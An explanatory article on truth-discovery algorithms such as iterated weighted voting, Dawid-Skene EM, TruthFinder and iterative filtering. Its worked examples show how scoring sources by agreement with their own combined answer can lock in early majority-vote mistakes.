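# Self-Reinforcing Reliability Estimates: What Happens When Sources Are Scored by Agreement with Their Own Combined Answer

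## What does it mean to score sources without an answer key?

Many systems have to combine conflicting answers to the same question. Doctors disagree about a patient, websites list different birthplaces for the same politician, and paid workers put different labels on the same image. When nobody has the correct answers, a common method is to judge each source by how often it agrees with the group's combined answer, give more weight to the sources that agree often, and then recompute the combined answer with the new weights. Database researchers call this truth discovery, and anthropologists use a closely related method called cultural consensus analysis. The method can recover correct answers from poor reports, but it can also strengthen a mistake that several sources share.

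In an early case from medicine, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual clinicians make errors when nobody has the patient's true record. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes their example, in which five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Anaesthetist A rated every form three times, several weeks apart, while B, C, D and E rated each form once. All seven ratings match for 16 patients but not for the other 29. For patient 2, A gave a 3 every time, C and D also gave a 3, and B and E gave a 4.

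Each field has its own names for the parts of this problem. The following terms cover all of them:

- A source is anything that gives answers to combine, such as a person, a website, a sensor, a diagnostic test or a model. Each anaesthetist is a source.
- An item is one question with one true answer, on which several sources report. The correct category for patient 2 is an item.
- The combined answer is the system's current estimate of the truth on an item, which it works out from the sources' reports.
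- Ground truth means the true answers, known independently of the sources under assessment. The anaesthetists' case has none.
- Reliability is the probability that a source is right on an item. A system can only guess at this number, and its guess is the estimated reliability.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine answers is majority voting. Every source gets one vote, and the answer with the most votes wins. Patient 2 would go into category 3, by five ratings to two, or by three anaesthetists to two if A's repeated readings count as one vote.

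The main attraction of majority voting is that it requires no knowledge of the sources. But it counts careful and careless sources equally, so it wastes information whenever their quality differs. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, considered five people who answer yes/no questions independently, two with reliability 0.9 and three with reliability 0.6. Following one of the two most reliable people gives the right answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a majority vote of all five. A weighted vote, in which each of the more reliable people counts three times as much as each of the others, reaches 92.7%. With these weights, the two more reliable people decide the answer when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

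### The best weight for a source of known reliability

For yes/no items there is an exact answer to how much say each source should have. A source with reliability p should get the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction inside the brackets is the odds that the source is right, so the formula's usual name is the log-odds weight.

| Reliability p | Odds of being right | Weight |
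|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.595 |

A source that guesses at random gets zero weight. It takes six sources with accuracy 0.6 to outvote one with accuracy 0.9. A source that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so its answer counts as evidence for the opposite.

The formula comes from comparing two probabilities. Suppose a source with reliability 0.9 answers yes and two sources with reliability 0.6 answer no. The probability of getting these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The answers are four times as likely if the truth is yes, although the majority answered no. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, giving 2.197 − 0.405 − 0.405 ≈ 1.39, the logarithm of 4. The sign of the total gives the better-supported answer, and its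 size measures how strongly the evidence favours it.

Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) still relies on it. The result holds when the sources make their errors independently and when yes and no are equally likely beforehand. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) consider only independence a real restriction, because it is easy to estimate from the data how often the truth is yes.

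A small change in one person's reliability can change the best rule for combining a group's answers. Shapley and Grofman took three people with reliabilities 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The log-odds weights give the person at 0.70 more weight than the other two together, so the best rule is to follow that person every time. If the lowest reliability rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the best rule becomes a plain majority vote. An error of ten points in one estimated reliability can therefore lead a group to use the wrong rule.

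### The circular problem and the loop

All of this assumes that p is known. If we had the true answers, we could estimate p by counting how often each source was right, as Gao and Zhou (2016) note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. Without those answers, the problem is circular, because good weights depend on reliabilities, and estimating reliabilities requires the true answers that the weights were meant to find.

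The usual way out is to guess one side, use it to estimate the other, and repeat. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give the general form. It starts with some set of weights, often equal ones, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and work out the combined answer on every item by weighted vote.
2. Keep those answers fixed, compare every source with them, and set new weights from the comparison.

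This cycle, called the loop, stops when the answers or weights barely change from one round to the next. In its simplest version, step 2 uses the agreement score, the share of items on which a source matches the combined answer. Published algorithms differ in how they turn agreement into weights.

### Scoring by outcomes and scoring by agreement

Outcome scoring compares a source's answers with the true answers. If a source gets k of m items right, its estimated reliability is k/m. This estimate can mislead when the record is short. Berend and Kontorovich point out that a source with a perfect record has an estimated reliability of 1 and so an infinite log-odds weight, even if the record covers a single item. For short records they use the milder weight k/m − ½. Scoring the source on more items addresses the problem, and the other sources' answers don't affect its estimate.

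Agreement scoring does the same arithmetic with the combined answer in place of the truth, so errors in the combined answer distort the scores. Take 100 yes/no items on which the combined answer is right 80 times. A source that is right on all 100 gets an agreement score of 80%. A source that makes the same 20 mistakes as the combined answer gets 100%, although its reliability is 80%. The worse source ranks first, and the log-odds formula would give it infinite weight. Collecting more items in the same proportions would leave both scores unchanged.

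Patient 2 shows how this works on real data. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates a separate set of error rates for each anaesthetist in each true category, put patient 2 in category 4, against five of the seven ratings. It put three patients in category 4, exactly the three to whom B had given a 4, so B has a perfect record on that category when measured against the method's own answers. That record makes B's 4 on patient 2 close to decisive, even though the same rating is part of the record. When *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* fitted the same model to the same data with Bayesian methods, patient 2 came out as a 3. Nobody can say which answer is right, because the true categories were never recorded.

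### How several fields met the same problem

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, considered the common case in medicine where the only standard for judging a new test is an older test that also makes errors. They proposed giving both tests to the same people in two populations where the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are each test's miss rate and false-alarm rate and each population's disease rate. Each population's two-by-two table of results has three free proportions, which gives six observed numbers to solve for the six unknowns. The method needs no perfect test, but it assumes that the two tests err independently among people with the same true disease status, and data from the two tests alone leave no spare numbers to check that assumption.

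Anthropologists faced a version of this problem with the people they interview. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) assumed that the ethnographer knows neither the answers to the interview questions nor how much each informant knows about the subject. Their model estimates both at once. *Culture as Consensus* reports good results in familiar domains from as few as four informants. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* page compares the method to losing the answer key to a test and reconstructing it from the answers of the people who know most.

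For some of the topics on that page, such as the names people have for ethnic groups or good things to do on a weekend, being right is almost the same as agreeing with other people. Shapley and Grofman allow for something similar in voting, where "correct" can mean whatever an infinitely large group would choose by majority. A patient's state of health is different, since all five anaesthetists could agree on it and be wrong.

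Database researchers took up the problem because of the web. TruthFinder, which Yin and Han published in 2007, scores websites and their claims together. A site's score rises when its claims look true, and a claim's score rises when trusted sites make it. The method also accounts for how similar competing values are. Berti-Équille, in *Truth Discovery*, credits it as the first to apply Bayesian analysis to this task.

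### Why people use the loop

The main reason to score sources without an answer key is that ground truth is hard to obtain. Berti-Équille describes the labour of collecting it as usually prohibitive, so even research datasets tend to have true answers for only some of their items. In medicine, *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* notes that a definitive diagnosis may involve additional risk to the patient as well as expense. The sources' answers, by contrast, are already available, and running the loop on them takes only computing time.

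The loop can also prefer a minority answer when the minority has the better record, which majority voting cannot do. Gao and Zhou constructed a case in which most of the workers on a labelling task guess at random. Majority voting keeps making errors in this case no matter how many workers take part, while the error of Dawid and Skene's method shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows. But Gao and Zhou also found that Dawid and Skene's method may lose accuracy when the model's assumptions about the workers are wrong, whereas majority voting is robust to such mistakes. Berti-Équille writes that current truth discovery methods generally assume that most sources are honest.

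An example from Li and colleagues shows how much can depend on the starting point. Three sources report the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
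| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right on all six. Li and colleagues use the table to illustrate how truth discovery can reach source 2's answers while majority voting gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace.

The loop can be run by hand with log-odds weights, although the formula is exact only for yes/no items. Equal votes settle every item except Gandhi, where the system must break a three-way tie at random. If it picks Porbandar, the agreement scores are 2/6 for source 1, 5/6 for source 2 and 4/6 for source 3, which gives weights of −0.69, 1.61 and 0.69. In the next round, Kenya totals 0 and Hawaii 1.61, so Obama's birthplace changes to Hawaii. Washington stays in Virginia, by 0.92 to 0.69. All six answers now match source 2, and further rounds change nothing.

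If the random pick is Mumbai instead, source 3 scores 5/6 and source 2 scores 4/6. The loop's answer for Washington's birthplace changes to Maryland, its answer for Obama's stays Kenya, and it settles just as firmly on source 3's answers, three of which are wrong. The table gives no reason to prefer either result, because sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on three items and source 1 sides with each of them once where they differ. The random guess about Gandhi therefore determines the loop's answers for Washington and Obama, and in both runs the favoured source ends with a perfect agreement score. The remaining question is when the loop reinforces correct answers and when it reinforces mistakes.

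## How do the main algorithms turn agreement into reliability scores?

The formula that turns agreement into weight partly determines whether the loop strengthens right or wrong answers. Researchers have built four main families of algorithm, for crowdsourced labels, clinical ratings, web data and numerical readings. They differ in how sharply weight rises with agreement, and in whether they count an uncertain combined answer in full when scoring sources against it.

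### Iterated weighted majority voting

The most direct version of the loop comes from Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. In crowdsourcing, many online workers label the same items for small payments. Suppose each item has L possible labels. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. On each item, add up the weights of the sources behind each label. The label with the largest total becomes the combined answer.
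2. For each source, calculate the agreement score, a, over the items it answered.
3. Give the source the new weight w = L × a − 1.

The algorithm stops when the results settle or after a set number of rounds. In step 2, it treats the combined answer as the truth, and Li and Yu call that answer the "golden standard". The combined answer includes no degree of confidence, so a label that wins by a tiny margin counts as much as a unanimous one.

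For yes/no items the weight is 2a − 1, which is 0 for a source that agrees half the time and 1 for a source that always agrees. Li and Yu derived this rule by minimising an upper limit on the error rate. It is also a straight-line approximation to the log-odds weight, accurate for sources that do little better than guessing. The two rules diverge at high scores, where 0.9 and 0.99 give linear weights of 0.8 and 0.98 but log-odds weights of 2.197 and 4.595. Li and Yu also tested a log-odds version and warn that it can be too risky when the scores are noisy, because the weight has no upper limit. In their simulations with 31 workers and three labels, both versions reached almost the same accuracy, and the linear one needed fewer rounds.

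A small example shows how the loop can correct a mistake. Five sources answer the same ten yes/no items:

| Source | Items it gets wrong | Share of items right | Agreement with majority vote | Log-odds weight | Agreement after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.9 |
| Q | none | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.0 |
| R | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| S | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
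| U | 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the majority is right on every item except item 1, where R, S and U outvote P and Q. As a result, P and Q each lose a point for being right on item 1, and R, S and U each gain a point for being wrong. The ranking is still broadly correct, because the other nine answers are right and the three weaker sources make most of their mistakes on different items.

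In round 2, P and Q outweigh the other three sources on item 1 by 3.58 to 1.22, so the answer changes to the right one. P and Q disagree only on item 10, where Q, R and S outweigh the other two sources by 3.01 to 1.79, and that answer is also right. All ten answers are now correct, so each source's agreement score equals the share of items it got right. The linear weights give the same ten answers.

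Q's perfect score would give it infinite log-odds weight in round 3. Even if the system caps the score at 0.99, Q's weight is 4.60, while P's is 2.20 and the others' are 0. Q is now a dominant source, meaning its weight exceeds that of all the others together, so the combined answer will always match Q's. This does no harm here because Q is right on every item, but the same calculation can converge on the answers of a source that is often wrong.

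### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene use expectation-maximisation (EM), a method for problems with hidden quantities, which here are the true answers. EM alternates between estimating how probable each possible true answer is and choosing the reliabilities that best fit those probabilities. Dawid and Skene describe it as a "slow but sure" way to find the maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the reliabilities that make the observed answers most probable.

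Gao and Zhou set out a simplified version for yes/no items in which each source has a single reliability, p. The combined answer on an item is a probability, y, that the truth is yes. The algorithm usually starts from the majority vote and repeats these steps:

1. For each source, compare its answers with the current y values. Its new p is the average, over all items, of y where it answered yes and 1 − y where it answered no.
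2. For each item, add up ln(p / (1 − p)) for the sources that answered yes and subtract the same quantity for those that answered no. Call the result S. The new probability is y = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

The first step scores each source by its agreement with the combined answer, giving partial credit. The second step takes the log-odds weighted vote and converts the total into y, the probability that the answer is yes. If y is 0.7, the first step gives a source that answered yes 0.7 of a match and a source that answered no 0.3. The combined answer still takes the place of the truth, but only to the extent that the current weights support it. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

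Partial credit does not always lead to a better result. On the ten items above, the method also starts from the majority vote and corrects item 1, giving the right answer a probability of 91%. It gives the right answer on item 10 a probability of 77%, but P then receives partial credit for its wrong answer on that item, while Q loses some credit for its right one. Over the next three rounds, the probability of the right answer on item 10 falls to 63%, 52% and 38%, and the method ends up with P's wrong answer. Its final reliabilities are 1.0 for P, 0.9 for Q, 0.4 for R and S, and 0.6 for U.

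Maximum likelihood favours this outcome because the observed answers are about 1.8 times as probable with those reliabilities as with the true shares of 0.9, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Ten items are too few to separate P from Q, so small irregularities in how R, S and U answer determine which of the two is rated higher. Iterated voting kept the right answer on item 10 because it rounded early, when Q happened to be ahead.

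Gao and Zhou note that an estimated reliability of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, even if it is a poor estimate. A source at 1, for example, has infinite weight, so every combined answer matches its own, and its next estimate is 1 again. They prevent this by keeping every estimate between a small number λ and 1 − λ.

In the full method, Dawid and Skene arrange each source's error rates in a table called a confusion matrix, with one row for each true category and one column for each answer the source might give. The table can describe a doctor who rates healthy patients accurately but sick ones a category too low, so the doctor's regular mistakes still provide evidence about the true category. But with four categories, the full method has to estimate 12 free error rates for each source, while the simplified version estimates one reliability. Li and Yu say that this flexibility often leads to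 overfitting on small datasets, meaning that the estimates follow chance patterns in the data.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) keeps the confusion matrix but replaces partial credit with rounding: the most probable category gets a 1 and every other category a 0 before the algorithm scores the sources. It converged up to 7.84 times faster than the original method, with similar accuracy. The rounded version closely resembles Lloyd's algorithm, a standard method for sorting data points into clusters, which Lu and Zhou (2016) adapted to crowdsourcing in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants*.

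### TruthFinder and its relatives

TruthFinder, the method that Yin and Han built for conflicting websites, scores every claimed value separately. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, restate it in a common notation alongside 11 other methods. Each source has a trust score t, and each claimed value has a confidence c. All sources start with the same trust, which Waguih and Berti-Équille set at 0.8 because that value gave most of the 12 algorithms their best precision. The steps are:

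1. For each value, add up −ln(1 − t) over the sources that claim it. Call the total σ.
2. Add a share of the σ of similar values. Two spellings or two partial lists of a book's authors can support each other in this way.
3. Convert the total into a confidence, c = 1 / (1 + e^(−γσ)), where γ is a constant called the damping factor.
4. Set each source's new trust to the average confidence of the values it claims.

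The loop stops when the trust scores barely change between rounds. The value with the highest confidence on each item then becomes the answer.

The term −ln(1 − t) comes from the probability that every source behind a value is wrong. If the sources are independent, that probability is the product of their (1 − t) terms, and σ is minus the logarithm of that product. The log-odds weight is the same expression with ln(t) added. For a very good source, ln(t) is close to zero, so the two weights nearly match. For a source that guesses on yes/no items, t is 0.5 and the log-odds weight is 0, but TruthFinder still adds 0.69 in favour of whatever the source claims. Because −ln(1 − t) is never negative, TruthFinder never treats a source as evidence against its own claim.

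The calculation also ignores the sources that claim something else. *Knowing What to Believe* (Pasternack and Roth, 2010) calls the method "pseudoprobabilistic". The basic version sets a value's confidence to 1 minus the probability that all its sources are wrong. If three sources with trust 0.8 say "yes" and two say "no", "yes" has a confidence of 0.992 and "no" has 0.96, although only one of them can be true.

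The damping factor reduces such figures, because sources that give the same value may have copied it from each other. With γ at 0.1, the setting Waguih and Berti-Équille chose, the two confidences become 0.62 and 0.58. But this also makes good and bad sources hard to tell apart. On the ten items above, trust scores after one round range only from 0.606 for R and S to 0.633 for Q. The three sources behind the wrong answer on item 1 easily outweigh the two behind the right one, and later rounds do not change this. TruthFinder never rounds its confidences during the loop, so a losing value adds nearly as much to a source's trust score as a winning one.

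Pasternack and Roth compared several related algorithms that differ in how they treat the number of claims a source makes. In Sums, a source's trust is the total belief in all its claims, so a source that is right 10% of the time can get a high score by making very many claims. Averaging the belief instead ignores the number of claims, so 90% accuracy over ten claims scores as highly as 90% over a hundred. Their Average·Log method multiplies the average by the logarithm of the number of claims.

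Pasternack and Roth's Investment method divides each source's trust equally among its claims. The belief in a claim is the total trust invested in it, raised to the power 1.2. The method then returns that belief to the claim's sources as trust, in proportion to what each invested. A claim with twice the investment of its rival therefore receives about 2.3 times the belief, and its sources have more trust to invest in the next round. Pasternack and Roth say that scores of this kind typically do not represent real probabilities. They ran every method for 20 rounds, which they found sufficient.

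Galland and colleagues' 2010 methods, which Waguih and Berti-Équille also restate, count disagreement as evidence against a value. In 2-Estimates, confidence in a value falls when sources claim a different one. 3-Estimates adds a difficulty score for each value, so that a right answer to a hard question raises a source's trust score more than a right answer to an easy one. After each step, both methods stretch the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, then blend the stretched scores with rounded ones. The user sets how much weight the rounded scores get, and a higher weight moves the result from a probability towards a true-or-false verdict.

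### Iterative filtering for numerical readings

Temperatures and star ratings rarely match exactly, so this family scores sources by distance. The combined answer is a weighted average, and a source loses weight as its readings move away from that average. Laureti, Moret and colleagues, in *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, give every rater the same weight at the start and repeat three steps:

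1. For each item, calculate the weighted average of the ratings, q.
2. For each rater, calculate V, the average squared distance between the rater's ratings and q.
3. Give the rater the new weight 1/V, or 1/√V in a milder version.

If the true variances of the raters' errors were known, and the raters had no systematic bias, 1/V would be the best possible weight. But V is measured from an average that includes the rater's own ratings. Laureti and colleagues show that this makes V smaller for raters who already have a large share of the weight. With many items, a rater with true variance s² and weight share f has

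V ≈ s² × (1 − 2f) + (the sum of f² × s² over all raters).

Suppose six equally good raters each have a variance of 1. If one has half the weight and the others a tenth each, V is 0.30 for the favoured rater and 1.10 for the rest. In the next round, the favoured rater's weight falls from five times that of each other rater to 3.7 times, still an advantage although its ratings are no better. If it starts with 80% of the weight, the ratio instead rises from 20 to about 33. With six equal raters, the advantage grows when the favoured rater's share is above two-thirds. Laureti and colleagues propose estimating the bias in V and subtracting it before setting the weights.

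*Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2013) takes a method of this kind, which Kerchove and Dooren had proposed for rating systems, and applies it to sensors. Its example uses eight temperature sensors read at three moments. The algorithm starts from the plain averages, 19.36, 19.67 and 19.81 degrees. Sensor 2, which read 19.42, 19.41 and 19.42, is the closest to them overall, and 1/V gives it a weight of 13.4. Its weight rises to about 2,240 in the next round and 6.47 billion by the sixth, when the algorithm stops. The final estimates are sensor 2's own readings. Sensor 1 was never more than 0.06 degrees from sensor 2, but its final weight is only 322.

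The reciprocal rule causes this because the weight grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. Rezvani and colleagues list two alternatives. The first, e^(−V), never exceeds 1, so sensors 1 and 2 would end with almost equal weights. The second decreases linearly with distance and reaches zero for the sensor furthest from the average. All three versions measure distances from the average as if it were the true value, and none tracks how uncertain that average is.

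### The first round

Nearly all of these methods treat the sources equally at first. Li and Yu set every weight to 1, Laureti and colleagues use 1/N for N raters, TruthFinder gives every source the same trust, and Dawid and Skene's method usually starts from a majority vote. The first combined answer is therefore the plain vote or the plain average, apart from any adjustment for similar values. *Decoding Information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally-distorted sources* notes that people often use the simple average when they have no further information. Because of this equal start, sources score higher at first if they are close to the majority. Rezvani and colleagues show that colluding sensors can exploit this weakness.

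There are exceptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues start EM from a spectral method, which draws its first estimates from patterns in the workers' answers. Gao and Zhou start from how often each worker says yes. If a share π of the items are truly yes, a worker with reliability p should say yes on a share

M = π × p + (1 − π) × (1 − p)

of the items. Suppose 80% of the items are truly yes and a worker says yes to 68% of them. Solving for p gives a reliability of 0.8, without comparing the worker with any combined answer.

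The method fails when yes and no are about equally common, since every worker then says yes about half the time, whatever their reliability. It also needs a value for π, which Gao and Zhou estimate from how widely the share of yes votes varies between items. Their equation for π always has two solutions that add up to 1, such as 0.8 and 0.2. Choosing the wrong one reverses every answer and turns a reliability of 0.8 into 0.2. Both solutions fit the workers' answers equally well, so Gao and Zhou choose the one in which the workers are right more than half the time on average.

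## How does an early mistake become permanent?

Every later round of the loop builds on the initial majority vote. In the five-source example above, that vote was wrong on one item in ten, and the loop corrected that error. With a slightly different pattern of errors, the same procedure keeps the vote's mistakes and adds another.

### A run that fails

Five new sources answer ten yes/no items:

| Source | Items it gets wrong | Share of items right | Agreement with majority vote | Log-odds weight | Agreement after round 2 |
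|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.0 |
| Y | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.0 |
| A | 1, 5, 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| B | 2, 7, 8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| C | 3, 9, 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

A, B and C are the better sources, and no two of them are wrong on the same item, so a vote of these three alone would be right on all ten. But X and Y make the same four mistakes, and on those items one more wrong answer is enough for a majority of the five votes. A is also wrong on item 1, B on item 2 and C on item 3. The majority vote is therefore wrong on items 1 to 3 and right on the other seven.

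X and Y, the two worst sources, now have the highest scores, 0.9 each, because they match this vote on every item except item 4. A loses points on items 5 and 6, where it is wrong, but also on items 2 and 3, where it is right. B and C each lose four points in the same way.

In round 2, X and Y have a total weight of 4.39, against 1.22 for A, B and C, so the combined answer matches theirs on every item. This changes only item 4, where A, B and C had outvoted X and Y, and the combined answer goes from right to wrong. Six of the ten combined answers are now right, one fewer than before the loop began. X and Y match all ten, while A, B and C match five each, which gives them a score of 0.5 and therefore no weight. Further rounds change nothing. This state is called lock-in, whether the answers in it are right or wrong.

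The linear weights lead to the same six right answers. So does the partial-credit version of Dawid and Skene's method, in which the estimated reliability of X and Y rises from 0.9 to 0.986 and then to 0.9998.

Someone who sees only the scores would find little to choose between this run and the successful one:

| | Successful run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement scores | 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
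| Average score | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Answers changed after the majority vote | 1 | 1 |
| Round of the last change | 2 | 2 |
| Right answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The failing run has the higher average agreement, and a statistical test of fit would not help either. Under the model behind Dawid and Skene's method, the observed answers are more than 2,000 times as probable with the final scores as with the true shares of 0.6 and 0.7. The model assumes independent errors. Under that assumption, two sources with reliability 0.6 would match on all ten items only about once in 700 tries, while two perfect sources would always match.

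The loop can also settle on the right answers. If the system began with all ten of them, X and Y would score 0.6 and the other sources 0.7. The right answer on each of items 1, 2 and 3 would then win by 1.69 to 1.66, so no answers would change. The same data therefore allow two final results, and the opening vote determines which one the loop reaches.

Opening votes can be right much less than 70% of the time. Li and colleagues cite an information-extraction task in which 62% of the true answers each came from only one or two of the 18 systems. They warn that methods that start by weighting all sources equally may depend on the majority being good.

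### Each source helps to choose the answer that scores it

On items 1, 2 and 3 the vote was three to two, so one changed answer would have reversed it. X's wrong answer on item 1 helped make the combined answer wrong, and X then scored a point for matching that answer.

The size of this effect is easiest to see with sources that know nothing. Suppose n sources, with n odd, each answer a yes/no item by tossing a coin. Against the truth, each would be right half the time. But a source's own vote is decisive when the other n − 1 split evenly, and the combined answer then always matches it. When its vote is not decisive, it matches the outcome half the time. If D is the probability of being decisive, the expected agreement is

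D + (1 − D)/2 = 1/2 + D/2.

Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, gives this relation for elections, where it links a voter's power to the chance of ending up on the winning side. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) attributes the measure of power to Penrose and counts the even splits with a binomial coefficient, C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2), the number of ways to choose half of the other voters. Dividing by the 2^(n − 1) possible votes gives D, so the expected agreement of a pure guesser is

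1/2 + C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^n.

| Number of guessers | Expected agreement | Log-odds weight for that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 101 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The correct weight in every row is 0. Kirsch shows that the excess over one half shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it matters most when few sources answer each item, as in many crowdsourcing tasks. In the seven datasets that Sinha and colleagues used, the maximum number of annotators per item ranged from three to ten.

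Unequal weights inflate some guessers' scores more than others, whereas equal votes inflate them all by the same amount. Suppose that five guessers have answered ten items, and that by luck one matched the majority eight times and the other four matched it six times each. Their log-odds weights are 1.39 and 0.41. On new items, the favoured guesser is outvoted only when all four others disagree with it, which happens one time in 16. Its expected agreement is therefore 0.94, and theirs is 0.56. These scores give new weights of 2.71 for the favoured guesser and 0.25 for each of the others. The other four now have a combined weight of only 1.01, so a lead of two lucky matches lets the favoured guesser decide every answer alone, although all five are still guessing.

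Adding more sources removes this effect only if they guess independently. Kirsch also analyses voters who share a leaning. On each question, they all have the same probability of saying yes, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each voter then ends up on the winning side about three-quarters of the time, however large the electorate. If the leaning is unrelated to the truth, a million such sources would each have a reliability of 0.5 but an agreement score of about 0.75.

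### A wrong answer moves credit to the sources that made it

For a yes/no item, the effect of a wrong combined answer on the scores is simple to calculate. Over m items,

agreement score = share of items right + (s − d)/m,

where s is the number of items on which the source and the combined answer are both wrong, and d is the number on which the source is right and the combined answer is wrong. For X, this gives 0.6 + 3/10 = 0.9. For A, it gives 0.7 + (1 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Each wrong combined answer therefore shifts the gap between a source that made the mistake and one that avoided it by 2/m. X was wrong and A right on two such items, so X went from 0.1 behind A to 0.3 ahead.

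These scores then apply to every other item, which is how a mistake spreads. The answer to item 4 changed between rounds 1 and 2 only because X and Y had gained points on items 1 to 3.

In the example, two wrong answers in the majority vote are enough to produce the same result. If C gets item 3 right and misses only items 9 and 10, the majority vote is right on eight of the ten items. X and Y score 0.8, A and B score 0.7 and C scores 0.6. X and Y still outweigh the others, by 2.77 to 2.10, so items 3 and 4 both change to the wrong answer and the run again ends with six right. C has answered eight items correctly, more than any other source, but its final agreement score is 0.4. That gives it a negative weight, so the system counts C's answers as evidence for the opposite answer.

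If B also gets item 2 right, the vote is wrong only on item 1. X and Y fall to 0.7, the other three outweigh them, and the mistake does not spread, but the loop never corrects item 1. A, which was wrong on that item, scores 0.8, while B and C, which were right, score 0.7 although their true share is 0.8. A, X and Y therefore continue to win item 1. If the estimated reliabilities equaled the true shares, B and C would win it by 2.77 to 1.66.

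Workers can also gain weight on one kind of item by doing well on another. Gao and Zhou analyse a crowd in which half the workers are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. Only about √m of the m items are rare. The first group does well on almost everything, so Dawid and Skene's method gives it most of the weight, and its guesses decide the rare items too. Gao and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 0.3, the method's total error is at least an eighth of the number of rare items. Majority voting still counts the second group's votes on the rare items, and its error rate falls exponentially as the number of workers grows.

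Li and Yu found a similar pattern in real data. Seventeen workers judged whether each of 159 photographs of faces showed a Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth. Two certified experts supplied the true answers. EM did worse than majority voting, which Li and Yu attribute mainly to workers who were good at one set of images and bad at the rest. Their own iterated weighted voting had the lowest error rate of the methods they compared, so EM's poor result there came from its more flexible model of the workers rather than from the loop itself.

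### Dominant sources

A dominant source, such as Q in the successful run, gets an agreement score of 1 regardless of its reliability, and the other sources' scores measure only how closely they match it.

The log-odds formula makes dominance easy because the weight has no upper limit. It takes 12 sources with scores of 0.6 to outvote one with a score of 0.99, and 18 to outvote one with 0.999, and no number of them can outvote one with a score of 1. With linear weights, a perfect score is worth 1 and a score of 0.6 is worth 0.2, so six sources with scores of 0.6 can outvote a perfect one. But limiting the top weight does not prevent dominance, because the other sources' weights can fall to zero. In the failing run, the linear weights in round 3 are 1 for X and Y and 0 for A, B and C.

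X and Y always give the same answer, so they act as one dominant source, although neither is dominant alone because their weights are equal. New evidence then has little effect. Suppose that new sources, right on all ten items, join after lock-in and the system scores them against its current answers. Each matches six of the ten and scores 0.6. If the system caps scores at 0.99, X and Y together have a weight of 9.19, so it takes 23 newcomers to correct item 4. With linear weights, it takes 11. Two newcomers would have made all ten answers right if they had been present for the opening vote.

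### Fixed points at 0 and 1

Since an estimated reliability of exactly 0 or 1 never changes in the EM version, any single source's answers are a fixed point of the method, meaning a state that both of its steps leave unchanged. Take any source k, set its reliability to 1, and set every other source's reliability to the share of items on which it matches k. Then apply the two steps:

1. Source k has infinite weight, so the combined answers are k's answers.
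2. Source k matches all of these answers and stays at 1. Each other source gets the share of items on which it matches k, which is the value it already had.

This argument does not depend on which answers are true, so it holds for the worst source as well as the best. The failing example has four such fixed points. X and Y share one, which has six right answers, and A, B and C have one each, with seven right answers apiece. Setting a source's reliability to 0 instead produces the mirror image of its fixed point, with every answer reversed.

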